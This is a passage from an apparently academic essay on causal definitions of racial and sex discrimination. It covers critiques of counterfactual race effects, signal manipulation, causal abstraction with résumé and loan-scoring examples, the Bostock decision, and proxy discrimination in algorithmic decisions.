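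The argument is therefore stronger against claims about whole populations. In *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020), Hu discusses studies that estimate how much of the racial gap in police killings would remain if Black and white people had the same incomes. Hu asks why race would affect policing in the same way in a society so different from ours. Weinberger and Mossé et al. propose ways to keep race in a causal model despite these objections.

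### Where race ends on the graph

*Direct Effects* also contains an argument that does not depend on modularity. Race affects wages partly because Black and white workers tend to have different kinds of jobs. One analyst may include a person's position in the labour market as a separate variable, while another treats it as part of how race affects wages. They may agree about every causal fact and still report different "direct effects" of race.

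The 15-point effect of race under the bank's original rule combines 4 points from the form field, 5 from the applicant's job and 6 from her neighbourhood.

| What the analyst separates from race | "Direct effect" of race |
| --- | --- |
| Job and neighbourhood | 4 points |
| Job only | 10 points |
| Neighbourhood only | 9 points |
| Neither | 15 points |

If discrimination means the direct effect of race, the bank discriminates by 4 to 15 points, depending on the row. Nothing in the data is a reason to choose one row over another. Hu thinks that choosing one means taking a view on what race is and which differences between people justify treating them differently.

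The analyst faces a similar choice when the other variables change along with race. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* quotes Hu's example of Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart, Greg, might have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 there to allow for the school's racial gap in grades, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby. An employer who rejected Jamal might have called back one of these Gregs and not another, so the analyst must choose among them before the attribute-level test can give an answer.

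### What people perceive when they perceive race

Greiner and Rubin's proposal to study perceived race seems to avoid these problems, because an experimenter can change what an employer perceives without changing anyone's race. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's 2024 paper, argues that the difficulty returns. It separates four questions:

1. What does perceiving someone's race include?
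2. Which cues make people perceive it?
3. What makes someone a member of a racial group?
4. What is race?

A researcher can leave the third question open but has to answer the first two. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think those answers depend on the fourth question.

They explain why with an imaginary society that believes in witches. People there think witches have occult powers and recognize them by their warts and pointed hats, but officially a witch is anyone who weighs less than a duck. An anthropologist called Ursula shows people a woman who waves a small stick and moves her lips. Ursula shows her to some people with warts and a pointed hat and to others without them, and records who screams.

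One group probably saw a witch casting a spell, while the other saw a woman talking to herself. They would have seen the same act by women of different weights if perceiving a witch meant only believing that she weighs less than a duck. Ursula can study this without believing in witches, but she has to know what her subjects believe about them to say what her experiment compared.

Experiments suggest that racial cues also affect more than beliefs about ancestry or skin colour. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (Rose, 2022) describes one example, a study by Gaddis of names that include Bria and Tamika. Birth records list about 80 per cent of children with each name as Black, but Brias' mothers are nearly four times as likely to have attended college. Close to 90 per cent of people in Gaddis's survey associated Tamika with being Black, while fewer than 30 per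 cent made that association for Bria. A name that clearly signals race to employers may therefore signal social class too. Bertrand and Mullainathan's check on mothers' education is some evidence that employers did not act on class, but it does not show that they inferred nothing about class from the names.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also cite research by Kunda and Thagard, who found that people are more likely to interpret a push as violent when the person pushing is Black than when he is white. In an experiment by Freeman and colleagues, people were more likely to categorize the same face as white when it appeared above a suit and tie than above a janitor's overalls. So race affects how people interpret other facts, and other facts also affect which race people perceive.

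These findings make it hard to believe that perceiving race is only perceiving skin colour. They do not establish the stronger claim that perceptions of race and of other facts are inseparable, because an analyst could represent the effect of clothing with an ordinary arrow from clothing to perceived race.

### Part of race, or a confounder?

Suppose prosecutors who learn that a suspect is Black also assume that he has probably been in trouble before. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of perceived race has to decide how to treat that assumption.

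The researcher could treat the assumption as a confounder, a separate factor that would distort the estimate, and remove it by giving the prosecutors identical criminal records for Black and white suspects. But if the assumption is part of perceiving race, removing it also removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that researchers who remove the assumption anyway are relying on the moral view that prosecutors should treat people with the same record alike, which may be a good view but cannot be derived from statistics.

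Nor do identical records make the suspects alike in every respect. A prosecutor who knows that the police arrest Black people more often may be surprised that a Black suspect has no previous arrests, but not that a white suspect has none. If both men were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, it is the white suspect's presence that may seem surprising. The usual notation for the effect of perceived race, with x for the facts in the file, hides this difference:

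$$E[Y(\text{Black}, x) - Y(\text{white}, x)]$$

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want the notation to show that the prosecutor interprets the facts in light of the suspect's race. In simplified form, their alternative is

$$E[Y(\text{Black}, x_{\text{Black}}) - Y(\text{white}, x_{\text{white}})]$$

where x_Black is the record understood as a Black person's record.

They apply this argument to Gaebler and colleagues' finding that prosecutors charged Black and white suspects in similar cases at almost the same rate. Whether equal rates mean equal treatment depends on how prosecutors should respond to a record that biased policing may have made longer. In Kohler-Hausmann's own research, prosecutors charged white people arrested for misdemeanours more often than Black people with the same charges and number of previous arrests. On the usual interpretation, this is discrimination against white people, but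 someone who thinks prosecutors may give less weight to arrests that result from discriminatory policing need not agree.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also reject separating discrimination by prosecutors from earlier discrimination, as Gaebler and colleagues do, because earlier discrimination helped to create prosecutors' current beliefs about race. That is a good reason not to treat a prosecutor's decision as isolated from history, but an experimenter can still change the race stated in a report and measure how the prosecutor responds, whatever the source of those beliefs.

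Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that testing for discrimination is possible and not misguided, and they do not dispute the moral conclusions that people have drawn from much of this research, including the résumé experiments. But they ask researchers to state and defend a theory of what race is and a norm of fair treatment. Kohler-Hausmann had similarly argued in 2019 that audit studies provide evidence of discrimination because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response.

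### When one trait matters in two ways

Rose, an economist, puts part of the critique into a model. A decision-maker sees a set of traits, X, such as skin colour, clothing and criminal record. The function r(X) gives the race that the decision-maker perceives, on a scale from 0 (most "white") to 1 (most "Black"). The decision-maker then chooses the action a that gives the highest value of

$$U(a, r(X), X)$$

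X appears twice because a trait can matter directly, through the race it suggests, or both. Rose defines discrimination as the part of X's effect that works through r(X).

Suppose a loan officer sees only whether an applicant is wearing overalls (X = 1) or a suit (X = 0), and perceives everyone in overalls as Black and everyone in a suit as white, so that perceived race r(X) = X. An officer who deducts 4 points for overalls makes the same decisions as one who deducts 4 points for being Black, so no number of decisions would reveal which officer the bank employs. An analyst could submit the missing combinations (a Black applicant in a suit, a white applicant in overalls) to a program, but nobody can make the loan officer perceive race without giving some cue to it.

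Rose suggests two ways around this. One is to find a cue that changes perceived race but does not otherwise matter to the decision. A name on a résumé is such a cue if employers do not care what else it suggests, such as social class. The other is to decide which facts should matter and compare people who share them. For example, Goncalves and Mello found that Florida highway patrol officers were less likely to reduce the penalty for minority drivers than for white drivers caught at the same speed. Calling this discrimination assumes that officers should ignore things like a driver's attitude.

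Adding more statistical controls does not always help, because they may also reduce differences in perceived race. Rose shows this with 1,905 Black and white workers from an American survey that recorded their speech. Listeners guessed each speaker's race from the recordings.

| Difference between Black and white workers | No controls | Controls for demographics, education and aptitude scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
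| Log wages | 0.248 | 0.047 |
| Share of listeners who thought the speaker was Black | 28 points | 11 points |

The controls remove 81 per cent of the wage gap, but they also mean comparing workers who sound more alike. If employers perceived race only through speech, the wage gap per unit of perceived difference would fall from 0.248/0.284 = 0.87 to 0.047/0.111 = 0.42, or by about half. But employers use other cues too. The controls barely changed the difference in skin shade, so rescaling by skin shade instead would leave the 81 per cent reduction almost unchanged. The right correction depends on how employers perceive race, which the survey did not measure.

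### Which theory of race does counterfactual fairness need?

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three theories of race and ask whether counterfactual fairness is compatible with any acceptable one. Essentialists divide people into races by inherited physical features, sceptics say races do not exist, and constructionists such as the philosopher Sally Haslanger define races partly by their place in a hierarchy of power.

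Kasirzadeh and Smart rule out scepticism about race because an analyst cannot change a property that nobody has. They add that constructionists use the concept of race to fight injustice, and that race in this sense arguably cannot vary separately from that purpose. That would leave only essentialism, which they consider scientifically outdated.

The step about constructionism is the weakest. A constructionist can imagine a person in a different place in the hierarchy, even if it is hard to say exactly how that person's life would have differed. Kasirzadeh and Smart also wrongly describe Kusner and colleagues' definition as keeping the person's other features the same.

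Kasirzadeh and Smart argue more convincingly against Kusner and colleagues' suggestion that experimenters can intervene on the perception of race. They point out that people disagree about what race is, so an experimenter still has to specify what is being perceived. They recommend that developers answer a list of questions before using counterfactuals, including which theory of race they have adopted and why, whom they consulted, and what justifies keeping almost everything else about a person fixed.

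### Two comparisons in *Bostock*

The instruction to "change one thing at a time" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). Two of the three employers in the case had allegedly fired men for being gay. The third had fired Aimee Stephens, a funeral-home employee, after she said she planned to live and work as a woman. The employees sued for sex discrimination under Title VII, which does not mention sexual orientation or gender identity.

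Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, describe a hypothetical from the oral argument in which a man and a woman each tell their employer that they have just married their partner Bill. If the employer fires the man and keeps the woman, sex seems to have made the difference. The employers in the case preferred to compare a gay man with a lesbian.

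| What stays the same when the man becomes a woman | The comparison | Would the employer fire her? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The spouse, Bill | A woman married to a man | No |
| Having a spouse of the same sex | A woman married to a woman | Yes |

Both comparisons change the employee's sex, but the employer treats him worse than the woman only in the first. The Court ruled for the employees. Gorsuch reasoned for the majority that an employer who fires a man for being gay objects to something it would have accepted in a woman. The Court could not have settled the case just by following the instruction to change one thing, because the two sides disagreed about what that one thing was.

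Before the decision, Dembroff and colleagues noted that both sides accepted this kind of test but formulated it differently. They argued that such tests "confuse more than they clarify", because employers discriminate based on the social expectations attached to sex, such as the expectation that men will marry women. *Bostock Was Bogus* (Berman and Krishnamurthi, 2021) instead criticizes the majority's reasoning as an interpretation of the statute's text.

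The same difficulty arose in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), which concerned a Tennessee law that bars doctors from giving minors hormones to treat gender dysphoria. The majority kept the diagnosis fixed and reasoned that changing a patient's sex would not make the treatment legal. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Justice Sotomayor, who dissented, thought the majority was trying to avoid applying *Bostock* by treating this case as different.

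### What the critique means for a form field

The problem in *Bostock* can also arise in software. Suppose a personnel program receives an employee's sex and one fact about his marriage. If the second field is "spouse's sex: male", changing the employee's sex from male to female produces a record of a woman married to a man. If the field is "same-sex spouse: yes", the same change produces a record of a woman married to a woman. The analyst changes one field in both cases, but the program may fire the woman only in the second. The result of an input-level test therefore depends on how the form records the other facts.

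The argument against modularity does not apply to the form itself. The bank's program stores race, job grade and neighbourhood rating separately, so an analyst can change R without changing J or Z. Under the original rule, the applicant's score rises from 57 to 61 whether or not her neighbourhood is part of her race. The four rows in the earlier table give different direct effects of A but the same result for do(R = 0).

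Hu and Kohler-Hausmann allow for such a test. In a footnote to the 2024 paper, they treat exposing someone to a cue and making them perceive race as different experiments. Changing a form field only exposes someone to a cue. They also explain the intervention on sex at Berkeley by asking readers to imagine that every applicant reports the same sex on the application form, which changes R but not A.

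A program can also give the same fact a different weight depending on race, much as a prosecutor might. Consider the rule

$$S = 40 + 5J + 3Z - RJ$$

The rule deducts one point per job grade from applicants in group 1, so someone with a grade of 3 loses 3 points and someone with a grade of 6 loses 6. It has no fixed penalty for race, but changing R still gives the correct difference for each application.

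Judging software requires a norm of fair treatment, just as judging people does. An input-level test cannot settle whether the bank may add 11 points for group 1 to offset earlier disadvantages. The race-blind rule passes the test, but someone who regards neighbourhood as part of race will say that the bank still bases its decision on race. Kohler-Hausmann rejects the usual way of distinguishing disparate treatment from disparate impact because it assumes that a factor correlated with race is something other than race. An analyst who finds that changing R never changes a decision can report that the program's decisions do not depend on the race field, but needs a further argument to conclude that they do not depend on race.

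## Signals and levels of description: two replies to the critics

If names, neighbourhoods and schools are part of what race is, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue, an analyst cannot put them in the same causal model as race and change them one at a time. Some philosophers and social scientists accept that race is a social construct but still want to ask whether it changed a decision. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race*, a 2022 conference paper, argues that many constructionist views allow people to ask what would have happened had someone been of another race, without relying on discredited biology. The analyst still has to decide what to change to answer that question. Weinberger changes a signal of race and leaves race unchanged, while Mossé and colleagues put race and the things that make it up in separate models.

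### Race as a bundle of sticks

In an earlier proposal, *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) describe race as a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood. Nobody can assign the whole bundle, but researchers can vary some of its elements. Sen and Wasow recommend two research designs. One exposes people to a racial cue, as the résumé experiment did, and the other compares members of the same racial group who differ in some changeable element.

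Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, recommend choosing elements of race that can change and are closely associated with it. Surnames meet the last condition, since about 90 per cent of people named Washington are Black and 98 per cent of people named Yoder are white. Almost everything in a person's life comes after their race and may be an effect of it. Studying one element reduces this problem, but Wasow and Sen call it only a "partial solution".

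Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, endorsed Sen and Wasow's idea of race as a bundle of sticks but suspected that such experiments change neither race nor its sticks, only the conditions under which people encounter race. Weinberger complains that Sen and Wasow do not say what belongs in the bundle or how the sticks relate to it. Calling a name a stick also doesn't explain why Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names they did. They wanted names from which employers would infer something about the applicant's race, so Weinberger thinks a name is better described as a proxy for race than as part of it.

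### Changing the signal

Weinberger's model has three main variables. C is a category such as race, S is a signal by which other people detect it, and Y is the outcome. In the loan example, C is the applicant's race (A) and S is the entry on the form (R). Outside the experiment, the signal tracks the category: a person in category c has the signal s, and would have had the signal s′ if they had been in category c′. The researcher keeps the applicant's qualifications, Q, as they are and compares

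$$Y(s', Q) - Y(s, Q)$$

Weinberger calls the change from s to s′ a signal manipulation. For the loan applicant, it means changing the race field from 1 to 0, which raises her score by 4 points under the bank's original rule. She is still a member of group 1, just as a Black applicant who sends out a résumé under the name Greg is still Black.

This differs from an ordinary intervention, which makes a variable independent of its usual causes. If a country named every newborn by lottery, people called Jamal would be no more likely to be Black than people called Greg, so neither name would signal race to an employer who knew about the lottery.

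Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned names at random, so within their experiment the names were not linked to anyone's race. But the employers did not know this, and interpreted the names using the link that exists outside the experiment. Weinberger argues that a researcher must use the same link to choose the replacement name, picking one that the applicant would plausibly have had if they had been white.

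The physical change to the résumé is the same on either account, so Weinberger's contribution is a rule for choosing s′. Suppose a loan form has the code 9 for "prefer not to answer". Entering 9 is a valid intervention on R, but it does not help an applicant who asks what would have happened if she had been of another race. Similarly, changing Greg to Maurice would have been a poor test of racial discrimination, because many people would not have recognized the signal. Rose calls the difference in perceived race between two people the racial "first stage" and argues that researchers need to measure it instead of relying on race as recorded in data.

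This rule is one reason Weinberger needs two variables, while Greiner and Rubin, who study only the decision-maker's perception, need one. Without C, nothing in the model explains why changing Jamal to Greg tests for racial discrimination and changing Greg to Maurice does not. His model also attributes the effect to race instead of to the name, so a researcher could in principle measure the same effect with photographs, as long as the signals the researcher changes account for everything the employer learns about race.

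Weinberger also applies the idea to a study that did not alter anyone's appearance. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night. They assumed that officers could not see a driver's race before stopping a car in the dark, so a larger disparity during the day would be evidence that officers were taking race into account. In Weinberger's terms, darkness blocks the signal without changing it. The comparison would be less informative on streets that are well lit at night, where officers could still see the driver's race.

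### Authentic and forged paintings

A critic could object that Weinberger assumes race exists apart from its signals, which a constructionist should deny. Weinberger replies with an example from the art market. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a painting sold for a high price because it was authentic. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but the researcher could list an authentic painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The experiment is informative even though the painting remains authentic, because buyers see the listing it would have had if it had been a forgery.

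Collectors pay far more for originals than for forgeries that look almost identical, and this is a social fact rather than a physical one. They care whether a painting really is authentic, and they treat certificates and catalogue entries as evidence of authenticity, not as what makes it authentic. Weinberger thinks race works similarly, in that a society regards people as having a racial status and treats their names and appearance as signs of it.

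The comparison is imperfect because who painted a picture is a historical fact, and society determines only how much authenticity is worth. Weinberger admits that it is much less clear what makes someone a member of a race. Citizenship may be a closer comparison, because laws create the status itself as well as its value. A passport is evidence of citizenship, but a forged passport does not make anyone a citizen. So a status can be entirely social and still be distinct from the signs officials use to recognize it.

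Weinberger also reinterprets an example of Kohler-Hausmann's. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann argues that an anthropologist who studied only the effects of capes would miss the significance of being a Royal. Weinberger agrees that dressing a commoner in a cape would not explain why Royals have privileges. But he thinks the disguise is a good test of whether pedestrians treat the two groups differently, if it fools them.

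### When there are too many signals

A résumé is an easier case than a face-to-face meeting, because a name can provide most of what the employer learns about race. Kohler-Hausmann describes a faulty test for sex discrimination in which a man and a woman attend a job interview in the same dress. To compare the two fairly, the researcher would also have to change the clothes, and knowing this requires an understanding of how gender works in society.

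Weinberger's main example is the first televised debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016. Some academics wondered whether viewers had judged Clinton by a different standard because she was a woman. They commissioned a play in which an actor of the opposite gender played each candidate, copying the candidate's words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than they had disliked the original. They asked why he smiled so much, and some found him effeminate.

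The play may not show that Clinton escaped discrimination, as it first appears to, because viewers may interpret a smile differently depending on who is smiling. Perhaps the male actor should have smiled less. The researchers would then also have to consider his tone of voice, posture and choice of words. As the list grows, it becomes hard to distinguish how viewers would have treated Clinton as a man from how voters treat male politicians in general. Weinberger accepts that the claim that Clinton's gender affected her treatment, however plausible, then has no precise causal meaning.

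Weinberger still thinks giving up on causal tests would be a serious mistake. An employer may legally reject a candidate out of personal dislike. If nobody could distinguish changing a candidate's race from changing everything about them, the law could not separate racial discrimination from personal dislike. He imagines a spectrum of cases, from isolated signals such as a name on a résumé to meetings where race affects how people interpret almost everything. He admits that his theory does not explain how to separate race from class, because a researcher has to assume some distinction between them before choosing a signal.

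### Race and its parts in separate models

Mossé and colleagues take a different approach. They do not deny that a name may be part of a person's race or gender. They begin by setting out Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument in three premises:

1. A person suffers direct discrimination only if their protected attribute caused worse treatment.
2. In a causal model, changing one variable must not already amount to changing another (modularity).
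3. Causal models of discrimination often need to include the things that make up the attribute, such as names.

These premises seem to imply that no causal model can express a claim of discrimination, because such a model would have to contain both the attribute and its parts. Greiner and Rubin avoid this conclusion by treating perception as the cause. Weinberger avoids it by denying that signals such as names are parts of race. Mossé and colleagues point out that the conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that all the relevant variables belong in a single model. They reject it and use causal abstraction, a formal way of relating a detailed causal model to a coarser one.

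Their introductory example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, people can correctly say that it pecked because the object was crimson, or because the object was red. The two explanations are compatible, but they don't belong in the same model. Nobody can change an object from red to blue while leaving it crimson, so a model with one variable for colour and another for shade would violate modularity.

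Mossé and colleagues therefore use two models. Whether the bird pecks depends on an object's shade in the detailed model and on its colour in the coarse one. An alignment function, τ, connects the two models by mapping crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. Being crimson is one way of being red, so there is no causal arrow from red to crimson.

An alignment is useful only if the two models agree about what interventions do. Mossé and colleagues call this requirement causal consistency:

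$$\tau(P^{\,I}_{\text{low}}) = P^{\,\tau(I)}_{\text{high}}$$

I is an intervention in the detailed model, and P with superscript I is the probability of each result after that intervention. On the right, τ(I) is the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. The equation means that an analyst gets the same answer whether they intervene in the detailed model and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and then carry it out in the coarse model.

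The bird meets this requirement. If someone replaces a crimson object with a cyan one, the bird stops pecking, as the coarse model predicts for a change from red to blue. A bird that pecked only at crimson would not meet it, because changing a blue object to crimson would make this bird peck, but changing it to scarlet would not. The coarse model treats both as the same change from blue to red, so it would be too crude to explain this bird's behaviour.

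For gender, the detailed model contains social and physical attributes, and the alignment specifies which combinations of them make someone a man or a woman. Mossé and colleagues mention names and pronouns, clothing and make-up, and attendance at a women's college. They do not think any one of these changes a person's gender by itself. But if someone called Andrew takes the name Anne, adopts she/her pronouns, starts wearing skirts and make-up, and enrols at a women's college, they have plausibly transitioned. The method does not depend on this theory of gender, because an analyst can base the alignment on another.

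Mossé and colleagues therefore relate A and R differently from Weinberger. If R is a name, Weinberger has it depend on race within one model, while Mossé and colleagues can place the name in the detailed model and race in the coarse one. Changing the name may then be part of changing race, without violating modularity in either model.

### Two alignments for one résumé

Mossé and colleagues describe a résumé study by starting with a detailed model of everything about an applicant that could affect a callback and then simplifying that model in two ways.

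One alignment keeps whatever appears on the résumé and discards the rest. This should lose nothing that matters to the callback, because the employer sees only the résumé. The other alignment combines the attributes that make up race into a single variable. A name and a university may be included in both, but skin colour belongs only to race and a telephone number only to the résumé.

Many different people could have sent the same résumé. Take two résumés that are identical except for the name, and call the most common race among the people who could have sent each one Race₁ and Race₂. If both alignments are causally consistent, then

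$$P(\text{callback} \mid do(\text{Race}_1)) - P(\text{callback} \mid do(\text{Race}_2)) = P(\text{callback} \mid do(\text{Résumé}_1)) - P(\text{callback} \mid do(\text{Résumé}_2))$$

The experiment measures the right-hand side, and the left-hand side is the effect of race. Researchers can therefore learn about the effect of race by changing résumés, even if the name is part of race. Mossé and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the alignment for race is consistent, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is.

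### Greg or Jamal, Harvard or Howard

A researcher could change the race an employer is likely to associate with a résumé by replacing the name Greg with Jamal, or Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues point out that these changes may have different effects. Suppose an employer responds to four otherwise identical résumés at the following invented rates, and an analyst assigns each résumé the race most common among people who might have sent it.

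| Name and university | Race assigned by the analyst | Callback rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greg, Harvard | White | 12% |
| Jamal, Harvard | Black | 9% |
| Greg, Howard | Black | 6% |
| Jamal, Howard | Black | 5% |

Starting from Greg at Harvard, changing the name lowers the callback rate by 3 percentage points, changing the university lowers it by 6, and changing both lowers it by 7. In the coarse model, all three changes are the same intervention, do(race = Black), which must lead to a single callback rate. The three rates are 9, 6 and 5 per cent, so causal consistency fails. An experiment that changed only the name would correctly measure a 3-point effect, but this would not be "the" effect of race.

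The analyst could accept a model that is only approximately consistent. Mossé and colleagues suggest choosing a measure of distance, D, between the predictions of the two models, and requiring it to be smaller than some number ε for every intervention:

$$D\big(\tau(P^{\,I}_{\text{low}}),\; P^{\,\tau(I)}_{\text{high}}\big) < \varepsilon$$

In this example, D can be the difference in callback rates. The analyst also needs a rule for combining the three effects into one. Mossé and colleagues mention the mean, the geometric mean and the maximum as possibilities.

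| Rule for combining the effects | Effect of race | Implied callback rate for Black applicants | Largest error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 5.3 points | 6.7% | 2.3 points |
| Geometric mean | 5.0 points | 7.0% | 2.0 points |
| Maximum | 7.0 points | 5.0% | 4.0 points |

The geometric mean fits the three rates best here, but an average describes a typical experience and can hide the worst treatment. Mossé and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued in 1989 that to understand sex discrimination, people should look at what happens to especially marginalized women, namely Black women. Someone persuaded by this argument might prefer the maximum, even though it makes the coarse model less accurate.

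The analyst also has to decide whether the 6-point penalty for attending Howard is an effect of race. The employer may prefer Harvard graduates whatever their race. Someone who thinks that attending a historically Black university is part of a person's race could reply that the employer's preference still disadvantages Black applicants. With causal abstraction, both sides can state their positions exactly, as different alignments, but the callback rates do not determine which alignment is right.

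### Would anything be left of race?

Mossé and colleagues object that Weinberger has to treat too many things as signals. His model must include the features a researcher holds fixed as well as those the researcher changes. To preserve modularity, he would have to say that an applicant's university, line of work, self-presentation and subordinate social position are all signals of race and not parts of it. That seems to leave nothing for race to consist of. They worry that this amounts to rejecting the social constructionism that caused the problem.

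Weinberger could answer that what remains is a person's status. On his view, whether someone counts as Black depends on their society's attitudes and practices, which do not change when a researcher alters the name on a résumé. This is a good answer for someone who claims only that social practices create racial categories, but it will not satisfy someone who holds the "thick" view that attending certain schools or living in certain neighbourhoods is part of being Black.

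The researcher could also reply that he never treats the features he holds fixed as irrelevant to race. In his hiring model, an applicant's qualifications are effects of race, so they reveal something about it. He holds them fixed because he makes the moral assumption that an employer who considers qualifications in this context is not discriminating. That assumption explains his choice, but it does not prove that race and qualifications can vary separately.

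Mossé and colleagues also doubt that a name is ever an isolated signal, citing evidence that perceived race affects how people interpret other facts about a person. Suppose an employer takes an engineering degree less seriously after reading the name Jamal. Weinberger can reply that the name caused the employer to discount the degree, so the gap in callbacks already includes that effect. The evidence makes it harder to say how the name led to a rejection, but it does not show that the name made no difference.

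Weinberger's model is sufficient for the race field on the bank's form. If a clerk types the wrong digit, the applicant's race stays the same, so few people would say that the entry is part of her race. Causal abstraction is more useful when the input is something that some theories count as part of race, such as a name, an accent or a university. A government register might also count as part of race if it determined which laws applied to a person.

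### How uniform are the effects of race?

Even if researchers agreed on what race consists of, its effects might vary too much for one variable to be informative. In *Restricted Racial Realism*, whose abstract appears in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Racial Realism'*, the philosopher Alexander Williams Tolbert argues that racial categories are too varied and unstable across different circumstances to support reliable generalizations in social science. Tolbert expresses stability as a form of conditional independence. If X is a supposed cause and F is the setting in which researchers observe it, the relation between X and Y is stable when

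$$P(Y \mid X, F) = P(Y \mid X)$$

In words, once researchers know X, learning which setting the data came from tells them nothing more about Y.

Total cholesterol is an example of a variable that fails this kind of test. It combines LDL and HDL cholesterol, and in the usual simplified account, LDL raises the risk of heart disease while HDL lowers it. Two diets could therefore change total cholesterol by the same amount but have opposite effects on that risk. The category "Black" in American income statistics is similarly mixed. It includes recent immigrants from Nigeria, many of them highly educated, and descendants of people enslaved in the United States, whose families had far fewer chances to build wealth.

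The importance of racial categories also differs between countries. Wasow and Sen quote research on Latin America and the Caribbean which found that in Haiti, where most people identify as Black, skin tone explains more economic variation than racial and ethnic categories do. In Guatemala, where the population is more evenly divided between Indigenous and Mestizo people, the categories matter more.

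Whether an effect counts as uniform can depend on how researchers measure it. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the ratio between the two callback rates was almost the same in Chicago and Boston, but the gap was 2.7 percentage points in Chicago and 3.9 in Boston. A model that predicts ratios would work well for both cities, but one that predicts percentage-point gaps would not.

Mossé and colleagues agree that it is unclear whether any plausible alignment for a protected attribute is even roughly consistent across contexts. How much inconsistency to tolerate depends partly on what the model is for. Researchers may have to accept larger errors in a theory meant to explain racial inequality throughout a society than in a model of callbacks for office jobs in two cities. Tolbert's doubts are therefore more damaging to general claims about "the effect of race" than to the finding that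 particular employers responded differently to particular names.

### Choosing whom to compare

Changing one feature can also produce an unusual comparison. In the loan example, changing only the race field on an average group 1 application raises the score from 57 to 61, but the resulting applicant has a worse job and address than the average member of group 0, who scores 72.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such interventions "strange", and Mossé and colleagues agree that it may be unclear what the interventions reveal about the groups as a whole. But an unusual comparison can still be the right one. If few women study engineering, female engineers are not typical of women, yet someone may reasonably believe that employers should give them the same opportunities as male engineers. Similarly, someone who thinks the bank should treat people with the same job and address alike has a reason to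 compare 57 with 61, while someone who thinks it should offset earlier disadvantages has a reason to compare 57 with 72.

Separate models make it easier to explain such choices. Suppose an experimenter sends a man and a woman to job interviews, both wearing skirts, to find out whether employers penalize men who do not dress as people expect. If gender and clothing are variables in a single model, holding clothing fixed implies that it is not part of gender, which is odd in an experiment about gendered expectations of dress. Mossé and colleagues' approach lets the experimenter treat clothing as part of gender and still hold it fixed, because the relevant comparison is between a man and a woman in skirts.

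They also apply the approach to *Bostock*. A coarse model could give gender four values instead of two, distinguishing men and women who conform to expectations from those who do not. A man's attraction to men would then help place him among non-conforming men, and firing him for it would be an effect of gender. If an employer treats gay men very differently from other men, a model that puts all men in one category will also be less causally consistent. That is an empirical reason to prefer four values, though it does not show that the law should protect people from this treatment.

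An experiment that finds no difference requires a further moral assumption. Suppose an employer calls back Greg and Jamal equally often when both went to Harvard, but calls back fewer applicants from Howard. Before concluding that the employer does not discriminate by race, an analyst has to argue that preferring Harvard to Howard is acceptable.

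## When other inputs reveal the attribute

An employer that prefers Harvard graduates to Howard graduates can turn away Black applicants without knowing anyone's race. Software can do something similar. Suppose a bank deletes the race field from its loan form and trains a program on old decisions in which loan officers favoured group 0. If neighbourhood predicts race well, the program may learn to deduct points for the neighbourhoods where group 1 lives, and so reproduce much of the old bias. An input-level test can't detect this, because the form has no race field to change.

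Neighbourhood is then a proxy, an input that carries information about the protected attribute without being labelled as it.

### Changing a proxy

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, distinguish an attribute such as race from proxies such as names, visual features and languages spoken at home. Like Holland, they doubt that researchers can intervene on race, but they consider intervening on a name more manageable.

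They ask the analyst to label some of the variables that the attribute influences. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory, such as the choice of department at Berkeley. A proxy is one that, in the analyst's view, should not affect the decision. They then define three kinds of discrimination:

- A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if a causal route leads to it from the attribute without passing through a resolving variable.
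- A decision exhibits potential proxy discrimination if a causal route leads to it from the attribute through a proxy.
- A decision exhibits proxy discrimination if changing the proxy changes the probability of any result.

With N for the proxy and Ŷ for the decision, a decision is free of proxy discrimination if, for all values n and n′,

$$P(\hat{Y} \mid do(N = n)) = P(\hat{Y} \mid do(N = n'))$$

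In the reviews NIPS published for *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), a reviewer asks how a proxy differs from a variable that is merely not resolving. The difference affects how variables with neither label are treated. The definition of unresolved discrimination takes a sceptical view, treating every influence of race as suspect unless it passes through a variable the analyst has labelled resolving. The proxy-based definitions take a benevolent view and allow any influence that doesn't pass through a proxy. If an analyst labels neither job nor neighbourhood, the bank's race-blind rule fails on the sceptical view and passes on the benevolent one.

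One of Kilbertus and colleagues' graphs shows why deleting a proxy may not be enough. Here it is with a name as the proxy and the job grade J as the other input:

```
A ───► N ───► Ŷ
│      │      ▲
│      ▼      │
└────► J ─────┘
```

Let N be 1 for people with a name common in group 1, and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that employers have discriminated against such names, so that having one lowers a person's job grade by one, and that membership of group 1 lowers it by another grade for other reasons. The bank gives 5 points per job grade and k points for the name:

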